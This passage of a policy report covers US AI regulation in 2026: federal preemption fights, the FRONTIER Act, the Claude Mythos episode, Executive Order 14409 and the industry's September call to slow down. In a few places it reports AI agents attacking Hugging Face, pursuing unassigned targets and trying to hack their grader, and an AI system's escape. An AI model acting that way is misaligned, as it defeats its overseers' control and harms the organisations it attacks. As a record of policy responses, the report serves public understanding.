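The campaign's clearest result is in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was meant to stop algorithms from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably hurried the change, although Colorado's legislators had already amended the law once. No state is yet known to have lost funds in the campaign. The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of withholding money or going to court, but it was wrong about the courts, because the Justice Department had already sued over Colorado's law.

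The administration also intervened against a frontier safety bill in Utah. The bill, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, proposed duties much like those in SB 53, plus child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) concludes that the White House helped to stop it, which is plausible because Republicans control Utah's legislature. In June Fiefia beat an incumbent Republican state senator in the primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

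In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides rules like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

Other states kept legislating on AI. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that tracks the bills. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it. Illinois passed its audit requirement, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The order thus seems to have had the most effect on a Republican legislature and on a law that its own state already had doubts about.

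### The June 2026 draft

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, made the first serious attempt to write one. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Unlike every earlier attempt at preemption, it offered federal duties in return for overriding state laws.

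The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still have regulated how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that laws on companion chatbots would survive, while the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois might not. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" those three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. The draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarking.

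In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these duties closely followed the state laws. CAISI, the federal testing center, would have been established in statute and received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

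The draft's audits went further than those in Illinois. "Independent verification organisations", licensed by CAISI, would have judged both whether a company's framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. The draft did not require companies to follow their advice, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far and reported that safety advocates were split over whether to accept the override of state laws in exchange.

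### Who rejected the trade

Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state protections instead of a floor. His group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

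On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were concerned about the word "development". A rule that makes a chatbot safe for teenagers may require a company to change how it trains the model, so the company could argue that the rule regulated development and was void. Obernolte's office answered that Congress would protect children in separate bills (The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*), which meant states would give up powers before those federal protections existed.

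Republicans were also unhappy. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Some senior Republicans, however, thought the draft preempted too little. House Democrats also did not want to give Republicans an achievement just before the midterms.

Trahan replied on 9 June that the text was open to changes and that federal rules were urgently needed (Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026)). Some safety advocates agreed about the urgency. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that the bill would start building the federal expertise needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would lose time. His opponents pointed out that states had been tightening their frontier laws every few months,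 and that preemption would leave all further changes to Congress, which had yet to pass a frontier law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the text and introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Section 9 replaced the freeze on "development" laws with a narrower rule that would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors, set conditions for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to everyone. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on laws of that last kind, so it could probably continue.

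Section 9 mentions "new" obligations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the three existing frontier laws.

| | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
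| Content of safety frameworks | A list of subjects to cover | A list of subjects, plus federal minimum requirements |
| Audits | Illinois only, from 2028, against the company's own framework | A yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, continuous checks on whether precautions are adequate |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Department may suspend its development, release or internal use |
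| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Enforcement | State officials | The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in |

The state laws miss a laboratory that spends billions before it sells much, but the lower revenue threshold would cover it. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Their verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with considerable risk remaining.

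Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then halt work on the model provisionally for 45 days, or for 90 days after a written finding, and could renew the order only with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. The Act would let an official intervene only once the danger was imminent, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden a risky release in advance and left the developer to judge the risk.

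The bill would also close part of the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in SB 53, because it would make "loss of control" a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, according to Trahan's summary.

### Safety groups after the revision

Several groups that had opposed or doubted the draft now praised the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose colleagues had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode's Nathan Calvin thought it "meaningfully better" than the draft. These statements come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable responses compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, though several also include criticisms. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill in August, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional statements.

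Americans for Responsible Innovation remained opposed. It objected that state laws would be preempted immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop, and that the preemption would no longer expire after three years. It also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is true except where the risk is imminent.

The objection about timing is strongest for SB 53, whose duties already apply. It is weaker for audits, because the only state audit requirement starts in 2028 and the bill gives Commerce 180 days to write its licensing rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill overall, suggested solving the problem by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement is ready.

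The reception partly supports Transformer's guess about the 2025 moratorium. A ban limited to state frontier AI laws met less resistance than a broader one. But the narrower ban also came with strong federal duties, and a ban without them might have fared worse in 2026 than in 2025.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no House action on the bill beyond referral to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

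On 19 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that replaces Section 9 with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. This answers Carson's complaint about a ceiling but removes most of what the industry wanted. CCIA has argued that a single national standard would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and a floor would not create a single standard, since New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois could require tougher audits. Trump, who asked for a minimally burdensome law, would have little reason to sign such a bill.

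### What caused the campaign

No state had a frontier AI law in the spring of 2025, so the first attempt to override state laws could not have been a reaction to one. Some supporters of the moratorium surely wanted to prevent another SB 1047, but the ban they wrote covered nearly every kind of state AI rule. Thierer and CCIA objected to the cost of many conflicting laws. The only state law the Justice Department is known to have sued over concerned discrimination.

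The best evidence that alarm over frontier AI caused the campaign is the White House letter to Utah, which shows that frontier safety bills were a target in their own right by 2026, even when a Republican wrote them. But the administration was hostile to most state regulation of AI companies, and in the quoted passage of the letter it does not object to talk of catastrophe. State lawmaking in general probably caused the campaign, and alarm about frontier models contributed mainly by adding a few bills to more than a thousand.

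Alarm had a clearer effect on the terms of preemption. The 2025 moratorium came with no federal rules, but a year later the main House preemption bill included audits and a power to halt dangerous models. The draft had long been expected, so its sponsors had probably started work before Claude Mythos alarmed governments that spring, but the warnings helped them argue for it. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system's escape that week, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". The sponsors had been revising the text since June, so the escape came too late to explain most of it.

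### Measured against the yardstick

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has overridden a state AI law, no court has ruled on the theory behind Trump's order, and the three frontier laws still stand. The campaign has weakened state law in limited ways, by helping to stop Utah's bill and probably by hastening Colorado's retreat.

The FRONTIER Act is not in force. It would be binding, cover more developers than the state laws, and impose heavier duties with larger fines. On four of the yardstick's five questions, it is stronger than any state law enacted so far. Whether it would lead to stronger rules nationwide in the long run depends on what the states would otherwise have done, and no state has yet enacted a power to stop a dangerous model.

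## Claude Mythos and Trump's June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal AI rules and trying to stop states from writing their own. In the spring of 2026, while Congress was still arguing over preemption, a model from Anthropic led the administration to start planning government tests of new models before release. Reporters covered the argument inside the administration almost daily, so the effects of the alarm are easier to trace here than in Brussels or London.

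### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect their models to gain the same abilities as they improved.

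Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. The company offered up to $100 million of free use and said it had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

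Unlike the letters of 2023, which warned about models that nobody had built yet, this warning concerned an existing model, and outsiders could check it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models, the Associated Press reported (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Using Mythos, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser that April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026).

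### Warnings to companies and banks

Senior officials were worried before Anthropic announced the model, whose existence a leak to *Fortune* had revealed at the end of March, according to Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to the heads of the leading AI companies about a week before the announcement, according to a CNBC report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). A White House briefing on Mythos had prompted Vance's concern, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. He told the executives that such models could let attackers disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns whose local governments could not cope, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. In Paris the year before,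 he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

A private briefing influenced the vice president before Anthropic's announcement. The announcement probably had more effect on what followed, because it brought in banks, foreign governments and Trump's own supporters.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury and urged them to protect their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports, however, that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting.

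The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a judge had blocked that instruction in March. On 17 April, however, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A Trump adviser told Axios that "everyone's complaining" and that the dispute had therefore gone up to Wiles (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

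At the end of April the administration kept Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations. The *Journal* describes this as a request, while other accounts call it a block. Most reports give national security as the motive, but one says officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) calls the arrangement "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

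### CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May CAISI, the testing center in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI would evaluate models before and after release, could test them in classified settings, and often received versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had not released.

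CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Mythos probably sped up the new agreements, but officials were building on an existing arrangement, since OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted such tests in 2024. Companies could still withdraw from the agreements.

Sources at the leading AI companies told Axios that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). The alarm was therefore producing voluntary cooperation partly by making it believable that the government would otherwise compel it, which was a real option at that point.

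### "Just like an FDA drug"

On the same day, Politico reported that the administration was circulating a 16-page draft executive order. It covered cybersecurity, models whose weights anyone can download, federal contracts and a review of the most capable models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further on 6 May. He said future models that might create security weaknesses should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and works. Taken literally, Hassett's proposal was close to the licensing requirement that Sam Altman had asked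 the Senate for in 2023.

The idea lasted less than a day. That evening Wiles wrote that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes much government intervention in business, said that importing the FDA's approach would overturn Trump's pro-growth policy. Bailey also thought the comparison was poor, because the FDA regulates stable, well-understood products, while AI models can behave differently in testing and in use. But he argued that the same week had shown that the government had no reliable way to anticipate new capabilities.

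Officials spent the next two weeks bargaining over the text. Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal that members of the administration had considered requiring early access to new models, and that some wanted to require a review for federal contracts. By 20 May the draft contained only voluntary tests and deferred the question of what to do if testers found a model dangerous.

Commerce wanted CAISI to keep its leading role, while the intelligence agencies wanted the work for themselves, arguing that CAISI's staff do not always have access to classified information. Bessent, meanwhile, was running much of the response from the Treasury.

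### The cancelled signing

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on their flights. "I think it gets in the way of—you know, we're leading China," Trump told reporters.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump in the hours before, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it, but he now argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow releases and help China, and that a later administration could easily make the voluntary process mandatory. An unnamed source gave Axios a simpler explanation,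 that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted".

Another possible reason, Politico reported, was that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. That may have made Trump less keen on the ceremony, but it does not explain why the text changed afterwards.

Industry and Republicans were both divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who compete with both, worked against it. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make the government test and approve powerful models before release, which went much further than anything in the draft. The people who weakened the policy were therefore a small group with direct access to the president.

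Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, took the objections seriously. A company that joined a 90-day review would release its model later than one that did not, and Chilson had pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who helped choose a model's early users would also be favoring some companies over others. But Frazier and Rozenshtein thought an order was worth these drawbacks, because without one the government would still get access to models through back channels, on terms it set case by case, as it was already doing with Mythos.

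Their reply answers the complaint about intrusion better than the one about a slippery slope. Sacks was right that voluntary practices tend to become mandatory, since California had recently passed a law requiring the safety frameworks that companies had been publishing voluntarily. That counts against the order only if a compulsory review would be a bad thing.

### The drafts and the signed text

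Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. The signed text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the 21 May draft in full, so readers can compare it with the signed text.

| | Ideas under discussion, early to mid-May | Draft of 21 May | Order of 2 June |
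| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory? | Some officials wanted required early access, or reviews as a condition of federal contracts | Voluntary, with an explicit ban on reading it as a licensing scheme | Same |
| Early access for the government | No period reported | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Which models | The most capable ones | "Covered frontier models", which pass a secret threshold for hacking ability | Same |
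| Who decides | Commerce and the intelligence agencies both wanted the role | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others | Same |
| If a model proves dangerous | Hassett suggested keeping it back until proven safe | No provision | No provision |

The two final texts are almost word for word the same except for the number of days. The calls of 20 and 21 May cut the government's possible access by 60 days and delayed the order by less than two weeks. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials shortened the period, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The larger retreat, from compulsory to voluntary, had happened before the calls.

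Most of the order concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 directed the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to write a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a framework under which developers could offer their models for review.

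The access period ends when a developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as the companies in Project Glasswing, which may be long before the public release. The text sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer just a week.

Earlier rules used training compute as a rough stand-in for danger, while the NSA's test should measure danger directly. However, the test covers only hacking, so a model would not count just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade its developers' control. The test is also classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly.

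Developers also have no say in whether their models get the label. "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," wrote Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute. The NSA can assess a model without its developer's cooperation and need not tell the developer the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Critics attacked the order from opposite directions. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, the analyst who had argued for overriding state laws, called it a win for the military-industrial complex and dismissed its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Events the following week supported Thierer's claim that the order was not really voluntary.

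### The memorandum and the Fable 5 directive

On 5 June, a day after House members published their draft Great American AI Act, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Its stated policy was to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications", according to Forrest. Officials had concluded from Mythos that such models were dangerous and that the military needed them. The memorandum addressed the military's need.

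Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, went to ordinary customers. If a user's request triggered these safeguards, an older and less capable model answered it.

Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Commerce gave only vague reasons in public, but it apparently acted on a tip from another company about a way around the models' safeguards. The Brennan Center also noted suspicions that Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon had played a part, though the administration's allies denied this.

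Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out using its model review to create any licensing or permission requirement. The directive did not violate that limit, which applied only to the order's section on model review. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) observed that the order did not affect export controls, and that any model given the NSA's label would be a strong candidate for them.

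The government's most forceful action in the episode was a command issued to Anthropic alone under trade law. It bound the company completely but set no standard for other developers to follow, and it came before the agencies had built the new testing process. The withdrawal was temporary. Anthropic sold later versions in the autumn, and by October it was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals.

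The US government also influenced who abroad could study the model. According to CNBC's sources, cited in PPC Land (2026), Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed US permission to share Mythos, and the US government generally opposed giving it to other governments. The Commission announced an agreement on access on 1 June.

### Did the alarm serve Anthropic?

Declaring a model too powerful to sell is good advertising for it, and Boak and O'Brien reported that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. Glasswing also gave some of the world's largest companies access to the model, which they would have to pay for once the free credits ran out.

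Sacks had made a political version of this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted by Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). On this theory, a company frightens officials into passing rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Amodei published a long rebuttal, according to Fortune (2025). But Anthropic does spend money on politics, including on a group that backs candidates who want tighter AI rules. Mythos also helped the company politically. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei was talking to the chief of staff of a president who had sworn never to deal with Anthropic again.

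Anthropic clearly gained from the alarm, but that does not mean the alarm was false. The best evidence comes from Sacks, who had strong reasons to dismiss it. In April he said that whenever Anthropic frightened people, one had to ask whether this was "part of their Chicken Little routine", but that on hacking he thought the company's warning was "more on the real side". The British test and Mozilla's repairs also support the warning. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, denied that Mythos was a "special model" and expected rivals to match it within months, remarks that were unlikely to help sell it. OpenAI nearly matched it within weeks.

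The order does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. It puts no burden on small developers, and one of Anthropic's main competitors supported it. The attention also hurt Anthropic, first when officials held back the expansion of Glasswing and then when the company had to withdraw two new models.

Sacks could still be right that the response was excessive, even if Anthropic told the truth. He said in a later podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and that companies could cope if they used the same tools to strengthen their defences.

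### Why the administration moved

Trump signed the order eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos, the quickest response in any episode from a government that initially disliked the idea of regulation. The order covers hacking but not the other dangers that safety researchers discuss, as one would expect from officials who were reacting to Mythos and had not accepted the wider case for regulation.

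Other factors also helped. Mitchell's sources mentioned fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks before the midterm elections, and Bannon told Trump in a letter that part of the president's base wanted tests. CAISI already had experienced staff and working agreements, so a proposal was available, as Kingdon describes. But these conditions were mostly in place before April, and the White House had shown no interest in a formal review by then.

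PPC Land describes Trump's June 2026 order as a voluntary version of the Biden order he revoked in 2025. That is roughly fair, though Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests, while Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself. The government may learn more this way when a company takes part, but if a company declines, the government learns only what the NSA can find out on its own.

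The alarm persuaded the vice president, the Treasury secretary and, up to a point, the administration's most prominent opponent of regulation that the danger was real. But it was not enough to produce a binding requirement after Wiles publicly rejected the drug-approval model in early May. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued after the cancelled signing that a voluntary scheme was the most this administration would accept, and the signed order supports their view.

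### The review in late 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. In the weeks before the deadline, companies were unsure what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, and the White House invited companies to a meeting about it the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, CBS News, 2026).

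A developer asks the government whether a new model meets the NSA's threshold. If it does, the developer can let government evaluators work with the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets, and the two sides then choose the first outside users together. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this process as one of the administration's most substantial attempts at a formal review.

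The White House had still not released the framework to the public on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered, who had seen the framework and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain had trouble getting access to new models that autumn.

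Conner's description seems about right for Anthropic and its closest competitors. A developer may legally ignore the government's worries and release its model on the thirty-first day, but it would know that Commerce could order it to cut off foreign users and that the Pentagon had tried to blacklist a company for refusing its terms. The review is closer to optional for developers with no government contracts and little to lose. It does not apply to Chinese developers, whom Clark expected to publish models with similar abilities within about 18 months of Mythos.

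It is also unclear who will do the work. CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested that the Treasury got its surprising role because it was one of the few places where federal cybersecurity expertise survived the cuts. He also pointed out that finding flaws is often easier than getting hospitals, schools and water companies to install the fixes.

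Companies still largely decide who may use the most dangerous models. In October Anthropic replaced its original arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing members to a "Specialized Access" level.

### Strength as law

Order 14409 binds only federal agencies. It applies to models above a classified threshold, so nobody outside the process can say how many developers it concerns. Those developers do not have to hand over models, report test results or delay releases. They face no penalty for declining to take part, though the government has shown that it can hurt a developer by other means. On paper, the order is weaker than Biden's reporting duty was, and weaker than the California law that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have to obey.

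The order is a clear advance on March 2026, when the White House had no process of its own for examining models before release. It remains in force in December, but it is as easy to revoke as Biden's was. The CAISI agreements do not depend on it.

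## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and Washington's response

In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg worked against an executive order that would only have invited companies to show new models to the government. By September, Musk agreed with a rival who wanted the whole industry to slow down. The warnings now came from companies that would themselves have to slow down, so it was harder for critics to dismiss them as outsiders' fears.

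### What the companies asked for

In July, before the CEOs called for a slowdown, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and senior scientists or executives from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked Washington only to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools.

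Over the same summer several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improved its models. His first reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the start of the summer. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

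The hack is well documented, but the speed-up is harder for outsiders to check because most of the evidence is inside the companies. The forecast is Amodei's own judgement. He did have support from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at his competitor OpenAI, who had said days earlier that no lab had solved alignment (making models do what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

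Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought the models of 2026 were worth studying, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training and instead proposed a three-step plan.

- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products.
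- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings.

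Sam Altman agreed within a day and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. He wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination. Musk posted "Dario is right." Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

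The cost of a slowdown to Anthropic depended on who else joined. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that included everyone would probably have preserved its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Slowing alone would have been expensive. Even accepting the evaluators was a concession, since they could publish embarrassing findings while investors were valuing the company.

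Jensen Huang called the risks overblown, and Zuckerberg also played them down. Huang's company, Nvidia, had an obvious interest because it sells AI chips. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, partly because a slower build-out would mean fewer orders for chips and data centres.

### "Hoax"

Trump first responded on Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen. He was harsher on Monday, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

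He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. The government did have some power over the companies, since the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it had to use export law because no statute dealt with AI safety.

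Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint, repeating his earlier charge that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. Sacks was more persuasive about responsibility, writing that if a company's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the companies were afraid of lawsuits.

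The AI companies had reason to fear liability. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI was facing a class action over the Hugging Face hack. A company can fear liability and also be sincerely concerned about the danger, and the fear may make it more careful.

On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these remarks and also reported that Johnson and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House.

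Johnson's remark is good evidence for the theory that self-regulation takes the place of law, because he controls the House agenda and used the companies' willingness to act as a reason not to legislate. But the Associated Press described him as largely deferring to the White House on AI, so he would probably have found another reason if the companies had stayed silent.

### Four bills without a majority

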